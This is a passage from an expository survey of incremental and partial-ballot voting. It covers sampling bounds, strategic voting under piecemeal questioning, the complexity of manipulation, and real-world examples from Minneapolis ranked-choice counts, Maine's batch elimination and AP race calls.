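For most of these rules, adding candidates has little effect on the sample size. With δ at 1%, going from ten candidates to fifty under Borda increases it by less than a quarter. STV may not need such large samples, because the number Bhattacharyya and Dey proved sufficient is far larger than the number they proved necessary.

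How much sampling helps depends on the margin. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite a result by Xia that if voters' rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution, the margin is usually either a fixed share of n or about √n. In the second case, ε is about 1/√n, so 1/ε² is about n and sampling doesn't reduce the number of votes needed.

The centre doesn't know the margin in advance, but it can estimate it from a sample of votes. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) gives methods whose sample size doesn't depend on the number of voters, but their possible error is a fixed share of the electorate. The centre can confirm a landslide this way, but in an electorate of a million it couldn't tell a margin of one ballot from a margin of a hundred.

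Micha and Shah studied what happens without any assumption about the margin. Under Borda, even a sample of all the ballots but one can fail to identify the winner. In the smallest case of their proof, three voters rank four candidates:

- Voter 1: a, c, b, d
- Voter 2: d, b, c, a
- Voter 3: c, a, d, b

With all three ballots, c wins with 6 points to 5 for a, 4 for d and 3 for b. But the ballots of voters 1 and 2 alone produce a four-way tie, those of voters 1 and 3 a tie between a and c, and those of voters 2 and 3 a tie between c and d. Micha and Shah count a prediction as correct only if every candidate in first place in the sample also wins the full election, so the accuracy here is zero. Many groups would not need such a strict measure. If the centre broke these ties at random, it would choose c about 42% of the time.

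In simulations with 1,000 voters and five candidates, the centre had to predict the candidates' whole final order. When voters largely agreed, it was right at least 98% of the time from only 30 ballots. When every ranking was equally likely, it was right at most 4% of the time. Both cases are extreme. In the first, nearly a quarter of the voters have exactly the same ranking, and in the second there is almost no difference between the candidates. Predicting only the winner would be easier than predicting the whole order.

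### Short ballots

The centre can ask every voter for part of their ranking and then stop, instead of asking a few voters for full rankings. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, study this approach with top-k ballots. They adapt the usual voting rules to use only the first k places, then measure how often the adapted rules pick the same winner as full rankings would, and the ratio of the chosen candidate's score to the real winner's. The two measures can differ sharply. If two meeting times would get 700 and 699 points from full rankings, a method that always picks the second has a ratio of 99.9% but never picks the winner.

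Bentert and Skowron use only the ratio, and warn that a high ratio doesn't mean the method usually finds the real winner. They compare top-k ballots with a scheme in which each voter ranks a few candidates chosen at random. Under Borda, even two candidates per voter give an estimate that is correct on average. Multiplying a candidate's share of wins in these comparisons by m−1 estimates its average points per voter.

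If voters rank only their top five of fifty candidates, the chosen candidate may, in the worst case, have only about a tenth of the true winner's Borda score. Under maximin, no method can guarantee a candidate with more than 1/45 of the true winner's score.

The simulations used 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters, with 500 elections for each setting. Under Borda, random subsets did clearly better when voters' preferences had some structure, and top-k ballots did better when the rankings were completely random. Having each of a few hundred voters compare two random candidates was usually enough for a high ratio. Maximin typically needed about a thousand voters who each ranked eight candidates. With fewer voters or smaller subsets, top-k ballots often did better under that rule.

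Top-k ballots did poorly when voters and candidates were spread along a line and everyone preferred the nearest candidates. The Borda winner is then usually near the middle, because no voter is very far from it. But a top-five ballot lists only the five candidates nearest the voter, so a central candidate appears on about as many ballots as most of the others. The information that would distinguish it is further down the rankings, which top-k ballots omit but random comparisons include.

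Random comparisons need a large electorate. If the twenty colleagues compare two of the fifty meeting times each, at least ten times appear in no comparison at all. Precise scores take far more people. With 21 candidates, about 1.1 million voters would have to compare one pair each for the centre to be 99.9% sure that its estimate for a candidate who wins half its comparisons is within 1%. (Bentert and Skowron print a figure of 72,000 for this, but that many voters would give only about 59% confidence.)

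The centre can choose the length of a short ballot by trying different lengths on old or simulated votes and taking the shortest that usually gives a good enough winner, a method Lu and Boutilier describe from their own earlier work. Once the ballots are in, it can also run the ordinary stopping test, since the result is sometimes already certain.

In *Query-Based Committee Selection*, Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) give the centre a fixed budget, and questions use more of it when they involve more candidates or finer distinctions. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, they looked for the 50 candidates with the highest Borda scores. The most efficient type of question had voters divide a set of candidates into a better half and a worse half. With it, the centre found exactly the right committee on a budget of about 130,000, while some other types needed roughly ten times as much.

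This result is less encouraging for stopping early than it sounds. By one of the study's formulas for the effort a question takes, repeatedly dividing every voter's candidates until the ranking is complete takes about 134,000 units, so the centre was exactly right only when it had nearly complete rankings. The first question also asks each voter for her own best fifty, which suits a committee of fifty better than a single winner. But the study has a useful finding about how to spread limited questioning among voters. Questioning a few voters fully worked better when voters agreed closely, and asking everyone for a rough division worked better when they didn't.

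### When the risk is worth taking

Early stopping makes most sense when the runner-up would serve the group almost as well as the winner. If two meeting times are nearly level on points, either will probably do. Yet exact stopping requires the most questions then, because small gaps take many answers to settle. Groups also schedule meetings often, so the questions add up, while an occasional second-best choice does little harm. A limit on regret is a natural stopping rule here because it requires no assumptions about the voters and restricts how much worse the chosen time can be than the winner.

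In an election to an office, however, even a small shortfall matters, because a candidate who would have won by one point loses the office. With exact stopping, the centre can show from the answers it has that the missing answers could not have changed the result. If it stops when a candidate has a 95% chance of winning, the losing side can reasonably ask for the remaining answers. Over a hundred such elections, up to five on average would have the wrong winner, even if the centre's probabilities were right.

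The number of voters also affects the choice. A sample of 1,060 ballots is irrelevant to a group of twenty colleagues. But in a two-candidate vote with a million voters and a 55% to 45% result, exact stopping requires the winner to have received more than 500,000 ballots. A survey of members' opinions could reasonably use the sample, whereas a binding vote might justify collecting enough ballots to be certain.

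The centre can announce a provisional winner and resume the questioning if anyone objects, because the earlier answers remain valid and a candidate's maximum regret cannot rise as more arrive. The group should still agree on the tolerance before the vote starts, because the leader may change several times during the questioning, and a centre free to choose when to stop could wait until its own favourite is ahead.

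## Voters who adapt their answers to the questions

Exact stopping gives the same winner as full rankings only if voters answer truthfully. If some of them lie, the centre finds the correct winner for the reported rankings, which differ from the voters' true ones.

Voters can gain by lying in ordinary elections too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three candidates could win, every voting rule allows this in some election, unless one voter dictates the result. In an ordinary secret ballot, though, a voter has to guess how the others are voting, while in an incremental vote she may be able to work it out from the questions. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that this gives voters who answer later an unfair advantage, and that dishonest answers can elect a candidate who suits the group less well.

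### A lie that pays only in an incremental vote

In one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, three voters use approval voting to choose among candidates a, b and c, with ties broken at random. Voter 1 is equally likely to approve only a or only c. Voter 2 is equally likely to approve only c or both b and c. Voter 3 values a win for a at 1, for b at 0.25 and for c at 0. An honest voter approves every candidate she values at 0.5 or more, so if voter 3 is honest, she approves only a.

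Voter 3 might be tempted to approve b as well, to make it harder for c to win. The table shows the four equally likely cases, with the value of each result to her in brackets.

| Voter 1 approves | Voter 2 approves | If voter 3 approves only a | If voter 3 approves a and b | When the centre asks voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | a wins (1) | a wins (1) | Second |
| a | b and c | a wins (1) | a and b tie (0.625) | Second |
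| c | c | c wins (0) | c wins (0) | Never |
| c | b and c | c wins (0) | b and c tie (0.125) | Third |

If everyone votes at once, honesty is worth 0.5 to her on average and the lie about 0.44, so she votes honestly.

Now suppose the centre collects one ballot at a time, starting with voter 1. If voter 1 approves a, the centre asks voter 3 next, because a second approval for a would settle the result. If voter 1 approves c, the centre asks voter 2 next for the same reason. This plan takes 2.25 ballots on average, and no other plan has a lower average.

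But if the centre asks voter 3 last, she can work out both of the other ballots. Voter 1 must have approved c, or the centre would have asked voter 3 second. Voter 2 must have approved b and c, because two ballots for c alone would have ended the vote. If voter 3 answers honestly, c wins, so she lies and also approves b, which gives b an even chance of winning.

### Restricting what the questions reveal

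Voter 3 lies because she knows her place in the order. If she knew only that the centre had asked her, honesty would still be better, at 0.67 against 0.58. She could then rule out only the case in which the centre never asks her, and her ballot makes no difference in that case.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that whenever the centre asks for whole ballots and voters learn nothing except that they are being asked, the vote has the same equilibria as an ordinary election. An equilibrium is a set of voting strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. They left open how to hide from a voter how many others have already answered, which she may be able to infer from the time at which she is asked.

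The centre can avoid the problem by always asking voters in the same order, so that a voter can't learn anything about the other ballots from her place in the order. But it can then no longer choose the most useful voter to ask next. In the example, the best fixed order is voter 1, voter 3, voter 2. It takes 2.5 ballots on average, so the saving over collecting all three falls from 0.75 of a ballot to 0.5.

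When the centre questions voters piecemeal, they can also learn from what it asks. If it asks only about possible winners, as Walsh also suggests, a colleague asked to compare Monday with Friday can infer that both can still win.

Conitzer and Sandholm show the effect with two voters and questions about one candidate at a time. Voter 1 approves either a and b or b and c, with equal probability. Voter 2 values a at 1, b at 0.75 and c at 0, and her honest vote is to approve a and b. In an ordinary election this is also her best vote, giving her 0.81 on average, compared with 0.79 for approving only a. But here the centre first asks voter 1 about a, and the answer determines whether it asks voter 2 about a or b first. If it starts with a, voter 2 knows that voter 1 has approved a, and she can make a win outright by not approving b.

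Conitzer and Sandholm's remedy is a nondivulging plan, in which each voter's next question depends only on her own earlier answers. Other voters' answers can affect only whether the centre asks it. If voters learn nothing beyond their own questions, the equilibria are again those of an ordinary election, because each voter could write down all her answers in advance.

In the two-voter example, the remedy adds no questions. The centre can always ask voter 2 about b, then c, then a if necessary, and still needs only four or five questions in total. In larger votes the remedy can add many questions, because the best methods use everyone's answers to choose the next comparison. In Lu and Boutilier's experiments, methods that ignored other voters' answers when choosing the pair needed roughly 70% more comparisons than regret-based questioning. A better-designed sequence might reduce that gap.

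Next-favourite questions meet the restriction automatically, because a voter's next question is always the same. In the round-by-round protocol, all voters answer at the same time, so they learn nothing from the timing as long as the centre keeps its list of surviving candidates secret.

The centre itself can still misuse what it learns. According to *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026), someone who chooses the order in which voters see the options can manipulate the result more easily if they know more about the voters' preferences.

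### When voters can see the possible winners

In *Lie on the Fly*, Naamani-Dery and colleagues studied a centre that uses Borda and asks one voter for one comparison at a time. Before each question, the centre shows the voter the current possible winners. The researchers reasoned that voters may learn this anyway by talking to each other or through a leak. The voter knows nothing else about the other voters' rankings and assumes that those voters are honest.

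Suppose a voter ranks c1 first, c2 second and c3 third, and only c2 and c3 can still win. The centre asks her to compare c1 with c2. If she says she prefers c2, her ballot can put c2 two points ahead of c3 instead of one. She loses nothing, because c1 can't win.

The voters in this study lie only when a lie might improve the result and can't make it worse. Naamani-Dery and colleagues proved that a false ranking meets this condition exactly when it keeps the possible winners in their true order, widens at least one gap between neighbouring possible winners and narrows none. The voter widens a gap by moving candidates who can't win into it. If she narrowed a gap, a candidate she likes less could win, depending on the other voters' ballots.

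Voters can't take back an answer, and the centre uses transitivity to infer further preferences from their answers. If the centre found a contradiction, it could invalidate the voter's ballot. A voter who lies must therefore keep all her answers consistent with some complete ranking, and her earlier answers may rule out a useful lie.

For example, suppose a voter ranks five candidates d, a, e, b, c, and only a, b and c can still win. The centre asks her to compare d with b. If she falsely answers b, she can answer later questions as if her ranking were a, e, b, d, c. This increases b's lead over c from one point to two and leaves a's lead over b at two. But if she has already said that she prefers d to e, e must also go below b, and a's lead over b falls to one point. The lie could now make b win instead of a, so she tells the truth.

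A voter who follows this policy never lies about two possible winners, because lying would reverse their order. Naamani-Dery and colleagues therefore propose a careful centre, which asks only about pairs of possible winners until it runs out of such questions.

### How much the lies matter

The researchers simulated voters who lie at every such opportunity. The centre chose its questions either at random or with a version of the expected-score method. In Naamani-Dery and colleagues' first experiments, from 2015, the voters ranked ten kinds of sushi. With 50 to 250 voters, the lies never changed the winner. With ten voters, they sometimes did:

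| How the centre chooses questions | Votes with a different winner | With a careful centre |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 4.25% | 0.37% |
| At random | 15% | 0.37% |

The 2019 version added three more data sets and groups as small as four. Lies made up about 0.3% of answers on three of the four data sets and 0.5% on the other. Choosing questions at random was again the most vulnerable method, with a different winner in 9% to 16% of votes, depending on the data set.

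Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that publishing the possible winners is "quite safe". The results support this for large groups, but less clearly for small ones. A low share of false answers can be misleading, because a vote among ten people might take 200 comparisons, and 1% of those would be two lies. The simulated voters were also cautious, and voters willing to risk a worse result for a likely gain would find more opportunities to lie.

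With the expected-score method, the centre needed fewer questions to find a winner when everyone was honest, possibly because lies kept some candidates in contention for longer. With random questions in the 2015 experiments, it needed fewer when voters lied, and the researchers could not explain why.

They say a careful centre needs more questions, but their 2019 results don't clearly show this. With expected-score questions, the careful centre needed about as many questions as the ordinary one. With random questions, it needed fewer on three of the four data sets, perhaps because comparisons between possible winners are more informative.

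### Manipulation and the two winner problems

A coalition that knows everyone else's ballots can work out its options by treating its own ballots as blank. It can make c win exactly when c is a possible winner, and it can stop c from winning exactly when c is not a necessary winner. Konczak and Lang pointed out this connection in 2005. (Their paper prints the first condition as c being the only possible winner. That is too strong, because the coalition needs only one completion in which c wins.)

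In the earlier plurality example, the centre could stop after fourteen of the twenty ballots because the six remaining voters could not have changed the winner even by conspiring. Once there is a necessary winner, that candidate wins whether or not the remaining answers would have been honest.

Xia and Conitzer note that blank ballots are a special case. If the coalition's members have already answered some questions, or if the coalition knows only part of the other ballots, it faces the general problem, in which any part of any ballot can be missing.

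Earlier answers can make the coalition's calculation much harder, as they can for the stopping test. Walsh showed that in a knockout with weighted votes, the calculation is easy when the members' ballots are blank, but NP-complete with as few as three candidates once the members have answered some questions.

### Easy to stop and easy to manipulate

Ideally, the centre could quickly tell when to stop, but a coalition could not quickly tell how to get its candidate elected. Walsh argues that these two aims conflict. If a coalition can quickly tell whether it can elect any given candidate, the centre can use the same method to decide when to stop whole-ballot questioning. It treats the voters who haven't answered as a coalition and checks whether they could elect anyone other than the leader.

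Plurality is easy in both respects, since the members of a coalition just vote for their candidate, while STV is hard in both. When a Condorcet winner exists, a rule that elects it is also easy to manipulate, because the coalition does best by ranking its candidate first.

Walsh's proof works in only one direction, however, so a rule can have a fast stopping test and still be hard to manipulate. In one of his examples, candidates compete in pairs in a preliminary round, and the winners go on to a plurality vote. This makes manipulation NP-hard, but the centre can still quickly tell when to stop collecting whole ballots.

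Borda and maximin are exceptions too. Both have fast stopping tests, but the hardness results for two missing ballots mean that manipulation is NP-hard for a coalition of just two voters. (Walsh's 2008 paper, written before the Borda result, lists Borda as easy to manipulate when votes have equal weight.)

If a coalition only wants to keep c from winning, the conflict is unavoidable, because the centre's stopping test also determines whether the coalition can succeed. Under Borda, for instance, a coalition can quickly tell whether it can block c, but may struggle to tell whether it can elect its own favourite. Hardness is also a weak defence in practice, since it concerns the worst case. Walsh cites work by Procaccia and Rosenschein showing that scoring rules can be easy to manipulate on average.

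### Voters who stop answering

A voter can also influence the result by refusing to answer more questions, which leaves the centre to decide how to score the candidates she hasn't ranked. Narodytska and Walsh mention in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* that the French Academy is said to have dropped Borda partly because voters had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists.

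Suppose one voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d and another ranks them d, b, a, c. The Borda scores are 4 for a, 4 for b, 1 for c and 3 for d. A third voter wants c to win. If she submits a full ranking with c first, c reaches 4 points, but she must also give 2 points and 1 point to two of the others, which puts at least one of them above 4. If she names only c and the centre gives the others nothing, a, b and c tie on 4, and c can win the tie-break.

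Under this way of scoring short ballots, a coalition can use the easy strategy of naming only its candidate. The modified Borda count removes much of the advantage by giving fewer points to candidates on short ballots. A voter who names only one candidate gives it 1 point, and a voter who names two gives them 2 and 1. Narodytska and Walsh proved that manipulation by two voters remains NP-hard under this rule. It is also NP-hard if the unranked candidates share the leftover points equally.

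Under STV, a coalition gains nothing by stopping early. If its short ballots would elect c, c still wins when the members add c to the end of any ballot that omits it and then rank the remaining candidates in any order.

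## Evidence from people and from real elections

Simulations show how many answers the centre needs, but only experiments with people can show how hard the questions are.

### Ranking five items at a time

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, questioned 432 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Participants judged countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, so the questions had right answers. There were 36 items of each kind, but each question showed only five, spaced six places apart in the true order, such as the 1st, 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th most populous countries.

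The researchers compared nine question formats. Depending on the format, participants named the top item, picked the top two or three without ordering them, or ranked all five. In most formats, they also predicted other people's answers. Each participant answered six questions in each of two formats, which gives 96 people per format.

The predictions let the researchers use "surprisingly popular" voting, which favours answers that more people give than the group expected. This method can recover the truth when only a minority is well informed, and the researchers' model classed fewer than a fifth of the participants as well informed. Its rankings of all 36 items were generally closer to the truth than those Borda, Copeland and maximin produced from the votes alone. In the better of two versions of the method, picking a top two and predicting other people's top two worked about as well as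 ranking all five and predicting the full ranking.

Participants spent about the same time per question on eight of the nine forms, and longer on the one that asked them to pick three items and then predict a full ranking. Most people rated every form fairly easy. The timings don't clearly support Hosseini and colleagues' claim that picking a set is less of a burden than ranking.

The timings suggest that on a short list, most of the effort goes into reading the items and thinking about each one. Ranking five items may therefore be little more work than finding the best one, even though it takes up to seven comparisons instead of four. A centre with five candidates might do better to ask voters for the whole order at once than to ask only for a favourite and risk interrupting them again.

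The study doesn't show whether the same is true of fifty meeting times. Because the items were evenly spaced, participants also didn't have to make close comparisons, such as telling the 7th largest country from the 8th, which a full ranking of 36 would require. No form included the main questions in incremental voting, which are to choose between two items or to name the next favourite after an earlier answer. People may also find it easier or harder to say which meeting time they prefer than to guess the price of a painting.

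### Races that first choices settle

Officials in some public elections use the same reasoning as exact stopping when they count ballots. Minneapolis elects its mayor and council by ranked-choice voting, the usual American name for STV. A candidate with more than half the first choices is a necessary winner under this rule, because candidates never lose votes while they remain in the count.

The city did not always take advantage of this. In 2009 the winning candidate for mayor had 73.6% of the first choices, but the ordinance still required a full hand count of every race, and final results took 15 days. According to the City of Minneapolis's *The 2013 Municipal Election* (2014), officials could have named the winners of 15 of the 22 races on election night. The council changed the ordinance in 2013, and that year first choices settled 14 of the 22 races on election night. In 2023 they settled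 10 of the 13 races, according to the city's *RCV process changes and results*.

In those races, a voting centre could have asked each voter for one name and stopped. But a race with only one or two candidates always ends this way, so the figures are weak evidence about races with many candidates. The voters had also already filled in their ballots, so stopping early would have saved counting and waiting, but not voters' effort.

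### "Mathematically impossible to be elected"

If nobody has a majority, officials start eliminating candidates. Some rules let them eliminate several candidates together, instead of one per round, when none of those candidates has a chance of winning. FairVote's *Explaining Batch Elimination in Ranked Choice Voting Elections* says this practice, called batch elimination, began as a way to simplify hand counts.

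Under the definition Minneapolis used in 2013, quoted by MinnPost (2013), it was "mathematically impossible" for a candidate to be elected if the candidate's current votes, plus all the votes that could still transfer from candidates with equal or fewer votes, would be less than the total of the next candidate up. Anyone with fewer votes than such a candidate was also ruled out. The city code of St. Louis Park, Minnesota, has the same test.

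The mayoral election of 2017 shows how this works. The table gives the round totals from the city's *2017 Minneapolis Municipal Election Results*.

| | First choices | After the minor candidates go | After Levy-Pounds goes | After Hoch goes | After Hodges goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey | 26,116 | 26,750 | 29,480 | 39,368 | 46,716 |
| Hoch | 20,125 | 20,912 | 22,754 | | |
| Hodges | 18,915 | 19,467 | 23,511 | 26,875 | |
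| Dehn | 18,101 | 18,574 | 24,028 | 27,358 | 34,971 |
| Levy-Pounds | 15,716 | 16,189 | | | |
| 13 minor candidates and write-ins | 5,549 | | | | |
| Ballots with no choice left | 0 | 2,630 | 4,749 | 10,921 | 22,835 |

The strongest minor candidate, Charlie Gers, had 1,233 first choices. Even with every vote for the other twelve minor candidates and the write-ins, Gers would have had 5,549, below Levy-Pounds's 15,716. Officials therefore eliminated all thirteen together. They could not eliminate Levy-Pounds in the same round, because the same 5,549 votes could have brought Levy-Pounds to 21,265, above Dehn's 18,101.

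This kind of batch elimination can't change the winner. None of the thirteen could have caught any of the top five, so all thirteen would have been eliminated before any of those five, and the order of their elimination doesn't affect which remaining candidate each ballot counts for. RCVis' *Minneapolis 2017 Mayoral* (2021) charts the count with one elimination at a time. Frey still wins, after 18 rounds instead of six.

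### Exact set or safe overestimate

If officials know only the first choices, the test in the city's definition finds exactly the candidates who could still win, provided that ties can go their way. MinnPost objected that the definition has nothing to do with being elected and only identifies candidates who can't "move up one notch". But suppose a candidate passes the test and receives every ballot that becomes free. That candidate catches the next one up, who drops out. With the votes this frees, the candidate can catch the one after that, and so on to the top. Judging by the first-choice totals alone, all five candidates who survived the first round in 2017 could still have won.

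Once officials know more than this, the test gives a safe overestimate. In later rounds it ignores that some ballots have no further choices to pass on. It also ignores any second and third choices that the voting machines have already reported, and this made the 2013 count slow. There were 35 candidates for mayor, and voters could rank three. Each of 32 candidates had fewer first, second and third choices combined than Betsy Hodges had first choices, so none of them could win. Officials still needed 34 rounds over two 12-hour days. MPR News' *A way to speed up vote counting in Minneapolis* (2014) describes how they had to establish whether Captain Jack Sparrow, with 352 votes, or Bob "Again" Carney, with 57, was eliminated first.

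City staff proposed eliminating, in the first round, every candidate who could no longer win, and estimated that this would have produced a result by early afternoon on the day after the election. Their test compares score bounds, as the round-by-round protocol does. A candidate can never have more votes than the number of ballots that name them, and the leader's total can't fall below the leader's number of first choices.

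Staff called the method mathematically sound. It is right about who can't win, but eliminating those candidates immediately can change who does. Suppose 21 people vote as follows:

- Ten name only A.
- Six rank C first and B second.
- Five rank B first and A second.

In an ordinary count, B drops out with five votes and A beats C by 15 to 6. The staff's test eliminates C first, because C appears on only six ballots and A has ten first choices. C's votes then pass to B, who beats A by 11 to 10. Lang warned about this danger, and a reader raised it in the comments under MinnPost's article. Officials can avoid it by eliminating a group only if each member's highest possible total is below the current total of every candidate who stays, because an ordinary count would then eliminate that group first anyway.

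Maine's former rule had a smaller flaw in that it could eliminate a candidate who could still win. As given in PocketLaw's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, it eliminated a candidate who couldn't surpass the next one up, even if the two could tie. Suppose A has 12 votes, B 10, C 6 and D 4. Even with all of D's votes, C would only tie B, so C and D are eliminated together. But if only D were eliminated and all four votes passed to C, B and C would draw lots for last place. If B lost the draw, C could take B's ten votes and win.

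In Maine's 2018 congressional race, officials used batch elimination to remove Will Hoar and Tiffany Bond together, as Penrose describes in *What is batch elimination and how did it affect Maine's ranked choice voting races?* The state repealed the provision in 2023. Under the Maine Legislature's current version of the statute, a candidate with more than half the first choices wins at once; otherwise, officials eliminate only the last-placed candidate in each round. IVN's *Maine Lawmakers Vote to Protect RCV Counting Process* (2025) reports that a legislative committee voted 7 to 3 against bringing batch elimination back and that the secretary of state considered it unnecessary. The headline gives the counting time as one minute, so batch elimination would save almost no time when a computer does the counting.

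### Ballots that run out of choices

Minneapolis saves its voters some effort by asking them to rank at most three candidates. But by the end of the 2017 count, 22,835 ballots, or 22% of the total, ranked no candidate still in the race. That exceeded Frey's 11,745-vote lead over Dehn.

Frey won under the city's rules, which count only the choices on the ballot. But if every voter had a full ranking in mind, Frey was not a necessary winner. Dehn would have won the final round if about 76% of the voters who cast those 22,835 ballots had preferred Dehn to Frey. The previous elimination was even less certain, because Hodges was 483 votes behind Dehn when 10,921 ballots had no choices left.

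A 76% to 24% split may be unlikely, and some of those voters may have had no view about the finalists. A voting centre could have asked them one more question, whether they preferred Frey or Dehn, but a city can't do that with anonymous paper ballots.

### When a news agency calls a race

News organisations name winners before officials finish counting, and their description of how they do it sounds like a test for a necessary winner. The Associated Press (AP), which has called American elections since the 19th century, says in an account published by WBUR (2024) that a race is won once "a trailing candidate no longer has a path to victory". MPR News' *FAQ* (2024) similarly says the AP calls a race only when the trailing candidates unquestionably cannot catch the leader.

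In a two-candidate race, the leader is a necessary winner only when the lead is larger than the number of uncounted ballots. Suppose the leader is ahead by 60,000 votes, with 100,000 ballots left to count. The trailing candidate could still win with just over 80% of them, so there is no necessary winner. The AP might call the race anyway if the remaining ballots come from places where the two candidates have been about even.

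The Associated Press (AP) uses statistical judgement to call winners. Its analysts consider which areas the uncounted ballots come from and how different groups of voters are shifting, according to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024). They also use AP VoteCast, a survey of voters in all 50 states, which helps the AP call some lopsided races as soon as the polls close. At that point there may be no counted ballots, in which case every candidate is still a possible winner.

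In voting theory, a call at poll closing is a very safe prediction, although the AP's Maya Sweedler writes that these calls are declarations and not predictions. It is closer to stopping when one candidate is extremely likely to win than to exact stopping. The AP also has to estimate how many ballots are left, while a voting centre has a list of its voters.

The AP is cautious in close races. It did not call the 2000 presidential election because the margin in Florida was too small, and in 2020 it waited four days after election day to declare Joe Biden the winner. Officials keep counting after a call, so the public learns the likely result sooner, but the call doesn't reduce the number of ballots to count.

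### Asking voters as the count goes on

Unlike the ranked-choice counts and the AP's calls, a two-round election such as the French presidential election involves asking voters for more of their rankings. It works like plurality with runoff, except that voters return for the second round only if nobody won more than half the votes in the first. This is a simple form of incremental voting, although people can change their minds between rounds or skip the second.

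There is much less evidence on protocols that test for a necessary winner after every answer or every round of next favourites. Kalech and colleagues, Dery, and Lu and Boutilier do not report any group using one to make a real decision. Their results therefore do not show how many people would answer a tenth question, or whether they would accept a winner announced before they had finished ranking.
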